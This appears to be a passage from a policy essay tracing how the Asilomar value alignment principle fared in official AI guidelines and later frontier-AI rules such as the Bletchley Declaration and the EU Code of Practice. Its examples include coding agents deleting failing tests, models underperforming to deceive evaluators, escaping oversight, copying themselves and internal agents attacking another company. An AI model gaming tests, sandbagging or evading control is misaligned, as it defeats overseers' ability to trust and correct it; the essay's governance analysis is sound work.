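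Suppose a software company wants reliable programs and values its customers' privacy. It chooses a coding agent for that reason, keeps it away from customer data and records who is responsible for it. These decisions all match the company's aims and values. The agent then deletes the tests that its program fails. The company has done what this sentence recommends, but its agent is still pursuing the wrong goal.

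NIST's list partly addresses an AI system's goals by saying that a trustworthy system should be valid, meaning that objective evidence shows it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. This is the closest any of the lists comes to the clause's "can be assured", and it is stricter than a promise. However, a system can meet a badly written requirement without doing what the company intended. If the requirement is that every test in a folder passes, an agent can meet it by deleting the failing tests.

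NIST later went further in a draft supplement on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, published in April 2024. The draft included misaligned or wrongly specified goals, and deceptive behaviour by AI systems, in its description of the risks that arise when people and AI work together. The final version in July kept that category but removed goals and deception from the definition. It instead described people's mistakes, such as relying on a system too much, becoming emotionally attached to it or treating it as human.

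### Far more capable systems

The Lords committee heard from people who worried about advanced AI. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk contributed to a submission, as the centre records in *Lords AI Committee written evidence*, and the committee visited Cambridge in November 2017. In its summary, the committee said that it had discussed "superintelligent machines" but believed the real risks and opportunities were "far more mundane". UNESCO's recommendation, by contrast, says that AI could in the long term challenge people's special sense of experience and agency. Even a perfectly aligned system could affect human self-understanding in this way.

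HLEG spent far more time on the subject. Its draft has a subsection on "Potential longer-term concerns", where the group first admits that members had found it "highly controversial" and had not agreed how serious the concerns were. The examples were artificial consciousness, machines that make moral judgements and act on them, and general AI that builds more powerful successors without supervision. The group thought the probability might be very low and the harm very high, so it wanted resources spent on reducing the uncertainty.

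According to a footnote on the last example, self-improving AI "might lose alignment with human values", even if its designers had carefully built those values in, because "goal-permanence and value alignment would not be assured". Goal-permanence means that a system keeps the same goals while it changes itself.

The delivery robot can show how this might fail. Suppose its designer has correctly priced each broken parcel at $10, so the robot drives at 6 kilometres an hour with padding and breaks 4 parcels. The robot then writes the software for its successor, which writes the next, and each successor prices a broken parcel 5% lower than the one before. The first 27 successors behave exactly like the original. The 28th prices a broken parcel at about $2.38. At that price padding costs more than the breakage it prevents, so the robot leaves it out and breaks 12 parcels. An inspector who watched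 only behaviour would have seen nothing wrong with the first 27 successors, although the goal had changed with each one.

The footnote and the clause both refer to designers, assurance, alignment and human values. The clause makes assurance a condition of building highly autonomous systems, while the footnote warns about a technology that the group placed in "the very distant future" and says that the problem does not yet apply to current systems. Alignment is not among the draft's ten requirements.

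#### From the draft to the final text

The public consultation didn't settle the argument. More than 500 commenters responded, and Smuha calls the inclusion of general AI "the most blatant example" of their conflicting opinions. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also responded, but the four headings in the summary of its *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's Draft* (2019) cover cybersecurity, openness, a culture of responsibility, and technological and policy solutions. According to Smuha, the expert group's members argued about general AI and artificial moral agents until the last hour of their last meeting. They widely accepted that assessing long-term risks mattered, but could not agree that general AI and artificial moral agents were such risks.

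Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns stayed in the draft. Both were academics who had co-written the AI4People article, whose five principles the draft had adopted. The story fits Smuha's remark that opinions on general AI often did not divide by stakeholder group. A separate dispute concerned "red lines", uses of AI that the group might have declared non-negotiable. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped to draft those, blamed industry representatives for removing the term. Klöver and Fanta count 26 of the group's 52 seats as held by industry and its lobbyists.

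Metzinger lost both arguments. Haggstrom had worked with him on late passages that the group did not adopt. In an op-ed quoted in Haggstrom's *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Metzinger wrote that the guidelines' real substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed". Even so, he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
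| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical principles | Five, taken from AI4People | Four, without beneficence |
| Requirements | Ten | Seven |
| More testing when | The system has more autonomy | People have less oversight |
| General AI | An example of a long-term concern | A footnote recording disagreement |
| Loss of value alignment | A warning in a footnote | Absent |

The section on long-term risks shrank to a short paragraph that calls for regular assessment of long-term concerns but no longer names any. General AI and superintelligence moved to a footnote, according to which some members saw them as possible long-term concerns while many others thought them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly overstate the change when they write that the section disappeared completely.

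The paragraph also kept the draft's statement that AI still needs trained engineers to "precisely specify its targets". The group seems to have meant this to show that the concerns were remote. But the delivery robot's designer specified its target to the dollar, and that precision did not protect the glassware.

The loss of beneficence may also have mattered slightly, since Jobin and colleagues had classified "aligning AI with human values" under it. Nobody in the group formally dissented. Smuha notes that every member signed, although each had the right to write a dissenting opinion. They included Francesca Rossi, who had wanted to extend the clause, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute.

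#### The missing IEEE chapter

IEEE similarly cut a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence that had appeared in the first two versions of its *Ethically Aligned Design*, in December 2016 and December 2017. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on alignment, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute chaired the committee that drafted the chapter.

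The chapter deals with goals from its first issue onwards. It argues that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems optimise more complex objectives with greater autonomy, and that adding safety afterwards may be difficult. The committee therefore recommended that developers ensure people can correct a system even if it has an incentive to defend its goals.

The March 2019 edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, which IEEE counts as the first edition, has no chapter on general AI. IEEE also dropped the chapters on autonomous weapons and mixed reality, so it did not single out general AI for removal. It kept a chapter on embedding values in autonomous systems, in which it advises designers to identify the norms of the community where a system will work, build them in and check the result. This is a form of alignment, and more practical than most. However, the edition no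 longer includes the argument that alignment gets harder as systems become more capable.

### Four texts outside the main lists

The strongest American passage on the subject predates the Asilomar clause. It appears in the US government's National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, published in October 2016, under the heading "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The passage starts from the possibility that AI systems will eventually rewrite their own software. It calls for research on systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals, on ways to confine a system during evaluation, on inferring users' values and intentions, and on values that can be proved to persist when a system modifies itself.

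The plan's 2019 update kept the passage. The 2023 update mentioned the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, including self-modifying AI. But the plan sets research funding priorities for federal agencies and places no requirements on companies, so it resembles Asilomar's Principle 2 more than the value alignment clause.

Smart Dubai came closest to adopting Asilomar's whole outlook. Its January 2019 principles promise to "give AI systems human values" and make them beneficial to society. They also call for tight control of self-improving AI and planning for long-term risks, and say that superintelligence should serve humanity as a whole. Read literally, the promise covers more systems than the Asilomar clause, because it isn't limited to highly autonomous ones. But it has no equivalent of the clause's "can be assured", so an engineer could try to give a system human values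 and fail without ever finding out.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a group of Chinese universities, institutes and companies issued the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019. The principles say that research and development should conform to human values, so the duty again applies to what people do. They also encourage continuous research into the risks of general AI and superintelligence, whereas HLEG moved those words into a footnote that same spring.

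Tencent's research institute published six principles in 2017, under headings usually translated as freedom, justice, well-being, ethics, safety and responsibility. Goal alignment could fit under ethics or safety, but it has no heading of its own. Tencent's list is the weakest of the four exceptions.

### References to Asilomar

Of these official texts, only HLEG's draft clearly cites the Asilomar principles, and it does so second-hand. A footnote describing AI4People's work lists the six sets of principles the project combined, starting with Asilomar's. The footnote doesn't mention the value alignment clause, and the reference doesn't seem to appear in the final guidelines. Smuha also names the Asilomar list among earlier efforts, but in her own article rather than an official text.

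The principles of the Lords committee, the OECD, the G20 and UNESCO do not name Asilomar, and neither does NIST's framework. The American research plan and the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* could not have cited the Asilomar list, because both came out before the conference. If there was any borrowing, it was by the Future of Life Institute, which compiled its list partly from White House and IEEE reports of 2016. Smart Dubai's wording on superintelligence and self-improving AI is so close to Asilomar's last two principles that it very probably drew on the list, though Smart Dubai's principles credit no source.

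## How alignment wording entered agreements and rules on frontier AI

Alignment entered official agreements and rules through governments' worry about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, rather than through the trustworthy AI lists. In April 2019 HLEG put general AI in a footnote because its members could not agree that it was a real concern. By November 2023 governments were worried, and that month 28 countries and the European Union jointly warned about AI that departs from human intent.

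### The Bletchley Declaration

In the Bletchley Declaration, agreed at the AI Safety Summit in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, governments warned of substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They blamed these risks partly on capabilities that nobody fully understands. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States among the participants.

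An earlier paragraph covers AI in housing, employment, justice and other parts of daily life. There the governments listed transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and most of the other usual properties of trustworthy AI. Alignment appears only in the paragraph on frontier AI. A bail score that learned from rearrests would therefore be treated as a fairness problem, even though a misaligned goal causes the problem.

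The declaration is not legally binding, and its signatories only "affirm", "encourage" and "resolve". They gave frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities. A developer that followed the declaration would still not have to show that its model was aligned.

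### The same words in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Recital 110, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, lists the dangers of advanced general-purpose models. It shares 15 consecutive words with the Bletchley Declaration, ending in "alignment with human intent". The wording almost certainly comes from the declaration, since the recital attributes the point to "international approaches" and the EU had taken part in the Bletchley summit. The evidence of borrowing is much stronger here than for the UNI Global Union principles, which share only a few phrases with the Asilomar list.

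A recital is an introductory paragraph that explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but does not create duties. The duties are in the Act's articles, and *Recital 114*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains their purpose. Providers of the riskiest models must identify and reduce the risks. They must also evaluate each model before first putting it on the market, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Recital 110 includes misalignment among the risks to look for, but neither recital requires developers to align their models.

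### How misalignment enters the Code of Practice

The EU left the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the chapter's three chairs, had said in 2017 that the word "assured" in the Asilomar clause might be too strong.

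Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. When the European Commission invited companies to sign, it promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories kept to the Code. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

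#### Listing misalignment

An appendix to the safety chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk, roughly large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause. It separates a model's capabilities, such as hacking, from its "propensities", or tendencies to behave in certain ways. An early version of California's SB 1047 had tested only for capabilities.

The first two of the ten propensities are "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values". The example given for the second is disregard for fundamental rights. Later items include acting without reasonable regard for the law, harmful resistance to goal changes, and seeking power.

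#### Assessing the risk

Every signatory has to assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Misalignment with human intent or values is listed first among its possible causes, so signatories have to consider it even if they say their model is aligned.

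The developer writes scenarios of how people might lose control of the model, tests it, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors and safeguards that fail. If the risk is too high, the developer must fix the problem and repeat the assessment before going ahead. It may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from sale.

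The Code is weakest in how it defines "acceptable" risk. For loss of control, the developer must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, but including its propensities is optional. A company could therefore set its highest tier at "can copy itself to outside servers and keep running there" and place its model below that tier without considering alignment. The final decision must still take the results of propensity tests into account, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give them.

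#### Giving evidence

The developer puts its evidence in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would fail. It must also include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports from independent evaluators. A signatory normally has to engage such evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified.

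The developer also has to specify in the Model Report which principles it intends the model to follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions and what it should refuse. This makes it much easier to check whether a model follows "human intent". If the specification forbids a coding agent from deleting failing tests and the agent deletes them, the AI Office can compare that behaviour with a written standard. But the developer writes the standard and could make it vague.

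Two of the Code's testing rules are especially useful for finding bad goals. Evaluators must minimise the chance that a model deceives them, for example by underperforming on purpose. They also get access, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code does not apply to the delivery robot, but testing the robot without its speed limiter would expose its goal in the same way.

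### The Code beside the clause

The value alignment clause calls for assurance about a system's goals and behaviour, while the Code calls for a justified judgement that a risk is acceptable. Suppose a new model deletes failing tests in 2% of coding tasks, against its developer's specification. Under the Code, the developer must treat this as a possible source of systemic risk. It could then reasonably conclude that the deletions will not cause anyone to lose control of the model, describe the fault in its report and release the model. The clause would not allow the release of a highly autonomous agent with this fault, because the developer already knows that the agent pursues the wrong goal.

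The Code also gives equal credit for improving a model's goals and for containing it better. If a developer estimates a 10% yearly chance that its model tries to escape oversight, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt succeeds, the overall risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. Training that made attempts ten times rarer would cut that risk to 1 in 100,000. Barriers that made success ten times rarer would cut it by the same amount, but they wouldn't improve the model's alignment. This flexibility is sensible for public safety, since barriers may work when training fails. But it means a developer could satisfy the Code with barriers alone, even if its model kept trying to escape.

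The Code mentions "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour, which are close to the proof that Russell wanted. They are one of eight examples of safety measures, and no signatory has to use them. Bengio explained the difficulty in July 2026 as co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The Code requires a signatory to use at least state-of-the-art methods and defend its conclusion to a regulator. That standard is higher than the "we'll do our best" that Bengio suggested in 2017, but still well below "assured".

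The Code is mostly stricter on duration than the clause's phrase "throughout their operation". Signatories must assess risks during development as well as after release. They monitor the model while it is on the market and update its Model Report when its abilities or uses change. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months. However, the duty to monitor ends when the developer takes the model off the market, while the clause would still apply to any downloaded copies that keep running.

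The difference matters for accidents inside AI companies. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. The clause may not cover such agents, because they were arguably not yet in "operation". The Code requires signatories to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

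The AI Office could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in July 2025. IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the rules applied from 2 August 2025 but became enforceable a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* calls 2 August 2026 the "original" enforcement date for another group of the Act's provisions, which suggests that their enforcement was delayed. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

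### From human values to human intent

The governments at Bletchley also started a series of scientific reports. In the second, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". They acknowledge disagreement over whose intentions and values count but do not resolve it, saying that the answer depends on the context and could be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

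The report came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before that month's AI summit in New Delhi. In its foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, backed model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He also tied safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power, but did not mention alignment.

| Text | Standard for alignment | Does it bind anyone? | What a developer must do |
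| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar clause, 2017 | Human values | No | Design systems whose alignment someone can assure |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Human intent | No | Nothing, though governments encourage testing and openness |
| AI Act, Recital 110, 2024 | Human intent | Not by itself | Nothing under the recital; the Act's articles require evaluation and risk reduction |
| Code of Practice, 2025 | Both, listed separately | Voluntary, but backed by the Act | Assess the risk, justify accepting it and report the evidence |
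| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Intentions, values or norms | No | Nothing, since it makes no policy recommendations |

The texts of 2023 and 2024 thus referred to intent instead of values, and the later ones referred to both. Intent is easier to work with because one can often ask people what they meant. It also covers the problem Russell started from, since King Midas never intended to turn his food into gold. But an agent that deletes failing tests because a manager wants to fool a customer is doing what the manager intends. Aligning an assistant only with its user's intent also gives other people no protection if the user is a misanthrope.

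Governments as different as those of China, Saudi Arabia and the United States may have found "intent" easier to accept because it did not commit them to a shared set of values. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same declaration endorses the protection of human rights. The EU had an easier task in 2025 because its Charter of Fundamental Rights already lists values that its member states accept. The Code could therefore refer to fundamental rights without reopening the argument over values. This partly answers Stefano Ermon's worry about defining human values, at least within Europe.

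A model may not learn the intended goal even when its developers state it correctly. Bengio and Clare's team describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The stated goal was correct, but the agent had learned a different one that produced the same behaviour in training. The team calls alignment in general "an open scientific problem".

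### What had changed since 2017

The Asilomar value alignment principle applied to "highly autonomous" systems, few of which existed when it was written. In 2023 governments could refer to models already in use. The Bletchley Declaration defined the frontier as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, and the AI Act uses a similar comparison. The models that meet this definition change as technology improves, but officials can usually tell which companies make them.

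Alignment had also moved from ethics, its heading on the Asilomar list, to risk. The Bletchley Declaration, the AI Act and the Code all treat misalignment as a source of danger. Researchers now also group it with safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses "value misalignment" as a keyword for finding papers on AI safety, next to "reward hacking" and "power-seeking". This change helped in practice, because a regulator can assess how likely a harm is without first deciding what is good. It also narrowed the subject, since a chatbot whose flattery leads one person to lose their savings is misaligned but hardly a systemic risk.

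Finally, governments can now test AI models themselves. In 2017 no government institute could have checked a developer's assurances, even if a law had required them. At Bletchley governments resolved to build up "relevant public sector capability", and the UK AI Security Institute has since tested models from several companies. Bengio and Clare's team report its 2025 results for two models on the steps an AI system would need to take to copy itself. Both models did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent on other steps.

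The three official texts (the Bletchley Declaration, Recital 110 and the Code's safety chapter) do not mention Asilomar, but the personal connections are much stronger. Bengio signed the Asilomar principles, co-chaired the Code's safety chapter and chaired the International AI Safety Report, for which Stuart Russell was a senior adviser. Bengio and Russell may have carried the idea from one setting to the next, but both had worked on AI for decades and did not need the clause to know about it.

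The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has also taken up the new rules. Its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares AI companies' safety frameworks with the Code's measure on identifying risks, and its *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains what the Code requires. The Code is far more useful than the clause for judging how companies identify risks, because it breaks the work into steps that an outsider can check.

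The US federal government's interventions in 2026 concerned capabilities. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. A perfectly aligned model with the same abilities would have raised the same concerns about misuse. The White House has since announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities but decided not to release it, so the public cannot check whether it covers alignment.

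## Why the clause left little trace in the lists

No drafter of the six official trustworthy AI lists seems to have recorded why the list left out the value alignment clause, and some may never have considered it. There is most evidence about HLEG, because several participants have described its work, but they write about general AI and long-term risks rather than the clause. Any explanation is therefore partly inference.

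Seven explanations are plausible, and more than one can be true. Readers can test each one against the lists or against accounts of how the lists were written.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Closest thing to a recorded reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The clause concerned future systems | Alignment drops out with general AI and returns once capable systems exist | HLEG's dispute over whether general AI was a realistic concern |
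| It gave officials nothing to measure or enforce | Drafters also leave out other demands that nobody can measure | None, though HLEG had instructions to be practical |
| Human rights law replaced "human values" | Rights appear where the clause has values | HLEG's stated reasons for starting from fundamental rights |
| Other headings absorbed the idea | Those headings still catch a system with a bad goal | HLEG's stated belief in merging principles |
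| Alignment researchers were absent | Groups with supporters of alignment treat it better | None |
| The list's origin put people off | Drafters avoid the whole Asilomar list | None |
| FLI moved on to other demands | FLI stops promoting the clause before officials write their lists | None |

### Present harms and future systems

AI researchers were arguing about priorities before the Asilomar conference. Three months earlier, Baum (2016), who studies global catastrophic risks, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many people in AI had reacted badly to the attention on superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who considered it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Dan Weld, who signed the principles, used the same word in comments to the Future of Life Institute. He was much more worried about a terrorist programming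 an AI system to kill Americans than about a system deciding to do so on its own.

An official who shared this view could leave alignment to researchers and work on privacy and discrimination. The European Commission's instructions to HLEG had a similar emphasis. According to a copy of the Commission's web page, *europa.eu AI* (2018), the ethics guidelines were to cover issues such as fairness, safety, transparency, the future of work and democracy, as well as rights including privacy, dignity and non-discrimination. Of these, only safety comes close to goal alignment. The Commission also wanted advice on "mid to long-term challenges", but as a separate task that would feed into policy.

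In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, the AI HLEG treated alignment as a problem for the distant future. The draft discusses five critical concerns, four of which were things that governments and companies were already doing or developing: identifying people without their consent, disguising machines as humans, scoring citizens and building autonomous weapons. The warning about losing value alignment was in a footnote to the fifth, on longer-term concerns, and it disappeared when the group shortened that subsection. The explanation's other prediction was also correct. Governments took up alignment in 2023, once they were worried about models already in use.

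But the clause also covered existing AI. FLI had put it under "Ethics and Values", and Toby Walsh and Francesca Rossi wanted to apply it to the systems of 2017. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that people were wrong to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, went further and split the distinction into four dimensions: how capable the AI is, how soon its effects come, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Three systems with misaligned goals can differ widely on these dimensions.

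| System | Capability | When the effects come | Certainty | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boat-racing agent that circles for points | Low | At once | Researchers saw it happen | A lost race |
| Bail score that learned from rearrests | Low | At once | An auditor can measure it | People lose their liberty |
| HLEG's self-improving general AI | Far beyond the systems of 2018 | In the distant future | Speculative | Possibly extreme |

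Only the third system is long-term in every sense. A drafter who thought "alignment" meant only that system could reasonably have postponed the subject, even though the goals of the first two were already wrong. The clause as adopted doesn't cover the bail score, but Rossi's extension does.

This explanation is the best supported of the seven, if it is read as a claim about how drafters saw alignment rather than what the clause covered. It fits HLEG and the House of Lords committee, which had set superintelligent machines aside to focus on "more mundane" risks. It fits NIST less well because NIST published its framework two months after ChatGPT's release, although most of the drafting came earlier.

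The two camps might have agreed on the clause without settling their argument. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on the supposed gulf between them, proposes "incompletely theorized agreements", a legal idea in which people support the same measure for different reasons. For example, someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about superintelligence could both want developers to check what a bail score really predicts.

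The division has lasted. *Mind the Gap!*, the 2025 study of papers on AI safety and ethics, found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp of the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch write that they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to the outsized attention that superintelligence and general AI receive while "highly capable models already demand urgent governance". Their position differs from Crawford's in 2016 because the present problems now include very capable models. For them, a coding agent that deletes failing tests would count as a present problem.

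### Nothing to measure or enforce

According to Smuha, the Commission asked HLEG to "rise above more abstract existing guidance", and the group had to work out what concrete steps a developer should take to protect human autonomy, for example. The final guidelines end with a list of questions for each requirement, so a principle that led to no questions would have been useless to the group.

The clause looked unpromising by this standard because it did not define "highly", some of its signatories doubted "assured", and Heather Roff wrote on the Duck of Minerva blog that "no one appears to have the terms clear" on value alignment. Fairness was easier to handle because an auditor can count how many loan applicants a bank rejects from each group, even if people then argue over which difference is unfair.

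However, the drafters kept other demands that were just as difficult. HLEG asked for AI decisions to be explained, even though one of its members, Sabine Köszegi, told Klöver and Fanta that the group's work had above all made clear how much research this problem still needed. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Thomas Metzinger complained that the guidelines "gloss over difficult problems" with rhetoric, and gave explainability as his example.

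HLEG could also have made the clause more precise, because a footnote in the draft sets out five levels of autonomy. At level 2, a system can learn, but only within a model of its task that people gave it. At level 4, it acts on its own model of the world and chooses its own plans for reaching the goals it is given. Replacing "highly autonomous" with "level 4 and above" would have been imperfect but clearer.

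Questions about goals would not have been hard to write either. For the delivery robot, an assessment list could have included "What do customers care about that the score leaves out?" and "Would the robot behave the same way without its speed limiter?" An engineer could have worked out in an afternoon that customers care about broken glass and that the robot would behave differently without the limiter. Trained systems are harder to assess because nobody writes their goals down, but a developer can still change a system's surroundings and see what it does, as researchers did when they moved the coin. These tests fall well short of assurance, but the lists included questions on explainability even though those didn't guarantee an explanation.

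Lack of enforcement explains even less, since nobody could enforce the lists either. HLEG wrote in its draft that the guidelines were not legally binding. The difficulty of measuring alignment probably explains why no list copied the word "assured", but not why the lists contained so little about a system's goals.

### Rights in place of values

In its draft, the AI HLEG argued for starting from fundamental rights because the EU has decades of agreed practice in applying them, which gives "clarity, readability and prospectivity for users, investors and innovators". The group also expected this approach to reduce uncertainty about regulation. Smuha calls the decision an important step towards common ground among 52 people with very different backgrounds. She adds that people looking for universal moral standards often suggest human rights as one of the most viable candidates, so the framework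 might also be acceptable outside Europe. Starting from rights also avoided a debate on the nature of human values, which suited a group with only six months to write its first draft.

The draft also uses the word "values" in a different sense from Russell's. It derives a principle from a right, and then a value that puts the principle into practice. In its example, the right to respect for human dignity leads to the principle of autonomy, and autonomy requires informed consent, which the group calls a value. Informed consent is a rule about how organisations treat people, whereas Russell meant what people care about, such as getting their glassware home unbroken. The word "values" appears on page after page of the draft, almost always in connection with what people and organisations should respect.

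If rights replaced values, the phrase "human values" should have survived where drafters relied less on rights law. Smart Dubai and the Beijing AI Principles both use it, but these are only two examples. Both texts also discuss superintelligence, so the drafters' interest in long-term risks could explain the wording equally well. NIST is a counterexample because it based its framework on managing risk rather than on rights and still did not ask for systems that share human values.

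The bigger problem is that the preference for rights explains very well why European texts leave out values, but not why they leave out goals. Rights can replace only the last part of the clause. HLEG could have written that designers must be able to give assurance that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems respect fundamental rights, which would have avoided the argument about values and kept everything else. The EU's Code of Practice did something similar in 2025.

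### Absorption under other headings

HLEG adopted AI4People's five principles in its draft because it believed in "the benefits of convergence". It said that merging the existing principles would recognise most of them while making their shared purpose clear. AI4People had claimed that its five principles captured the meaning of all 47 it started from. An HLEG member who believed this could honestly think that the guidelines already included the clause. That might be why Rossi signed them, but she may have had other reasons.

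In this way, the lists retain the clause's requirement about behaviour but not the one about goals, which is why the delivery robot with the speed limiter can satisfy the lists.

AI4People's account of risk helps to explain the difference. Floridi and colleagues describe four things people can do with AI: use it well, underuse it, overuse it or misuse it. They trace underuse to causes such as fear and ignorance, and overuse and misuse to causes such as greed, malicious intent and people's "misaligned incentives". This framework covers a great deal, but it doesn't easily fit a coding agent that deletes failing tests. The company using the agent has given it a suitable job, in a sensible amount and for an honest purpose. One could call the result overuse, since the company trusted the agent too much. But the remedy would then be to use the agent less, when the company may only need an agent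 whose goal is working software.

Absorption therefore explains the loss of the clause's name well, but only partly explains the loss of its content. The governments at Bletchley later listed most of the old headings and still added a separate warning about alignment, which is further evidence that the headings were not enough.

### Who was in the room

The claim that alignment researchers were absent is literally true of HLEG. None of the 52 job descriptions in *europa.eu AI* mentions alignment or the long-term safety of AI. But the list includes FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, listed as a founding engineer of Skype and Kazaa, and Francesca Rossi, listed as a researcher at IBM. The Commission chose the members from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*, so it evidently did not try to keep such people out.

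Tallinn also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Two CSER researchers, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, were outside advisers to HLEG, according to the centre's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019). It is unknown whether Tallinn, Rossi or the two advisers ever proposed anything like the clause.

AI4People was better represented on HLEG, with four of its article's 13 authors as members: Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum, Luciano Floridi and Rossi. One of the clause's two known sympathisers in the group had therefore also co-written the AI4People synthesis, which left the clause out.

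#### How the group made decisions

Under its rules, HLEG was to decide by consensus and vote only if consensus failed. Suppose that each of the 52 members had a 5% chance of finding a sentence unacceptable, independently of the others, and that a single objection was enough to remove it. The chance that nobody objected would be 0.95 to the power of 52, or about 7%, so the sentence would have been removed about 93% of the time. At the same rate of dissent, about 7 of the 147 people in the Asilomar photograph caption would have objected, roughly half the number needed to block a principle, and the sentence would have passed easily.

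The real process was more flexible than this. Smuha points out that the guidelines carried a note on their first page saying members did not necessarily agree with every statement, and the December draft had included the disputed long-term concerns. Still, a few determined opponents had far more power in the HLEG than at Asilomar, particularly if they were willing to leave, as Dignum and Floridi reportedly were. The timetable also helped them. The group had nine months to write the guidelines and was working on a second report at the same time, so deleting a disputed passage was often the easiest way to end an argument.

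#### Metzinger's account

Metzinger blamed the group's membership. On 19 March 2019, the second day of HLEG's final drafting meeting, he was on a panel at the European Parliament (2019), where the slides listed the group's members as 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. He complained that there were "only 4 philosophers" and called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" and "short-sighted". His list of unsolved issues included general AI, explicability and artificial consciousness. In a written answer to the Parliament, Breton (2022), then a European commissioner, put the final membership at 50, with 23 still from industry, so industry's share had not fallen.

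Others supported much of this. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that its industry members were keen to play down the risks of AI. She also said the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Haggstrom agreed with Metzinger that industry cultivated ethical debates to buy time.

Industry's influence explains the lost red lines much better than the lost warning about alignment. A company that sells facial recognition has an obvious reason to oppose a ban on it, but much less reason to oppose a footnote about self-improving AI in the very distant future. IBM, Rossi's employer, was calling for AI aligned with users' values in its design guide. Besides, the two people who reportedly threatened to leave over the long-term concerns were academics.

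More philosophers would not necessarily have helped Metzinger, since Floridi was also a philosopher. Metzinger's own view did not lead naturally to the clause either. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy, and he warned that good, robust AI would make an unethical government more effective. These views are a reason to put duties on governments and companies before asking what a system pursues.

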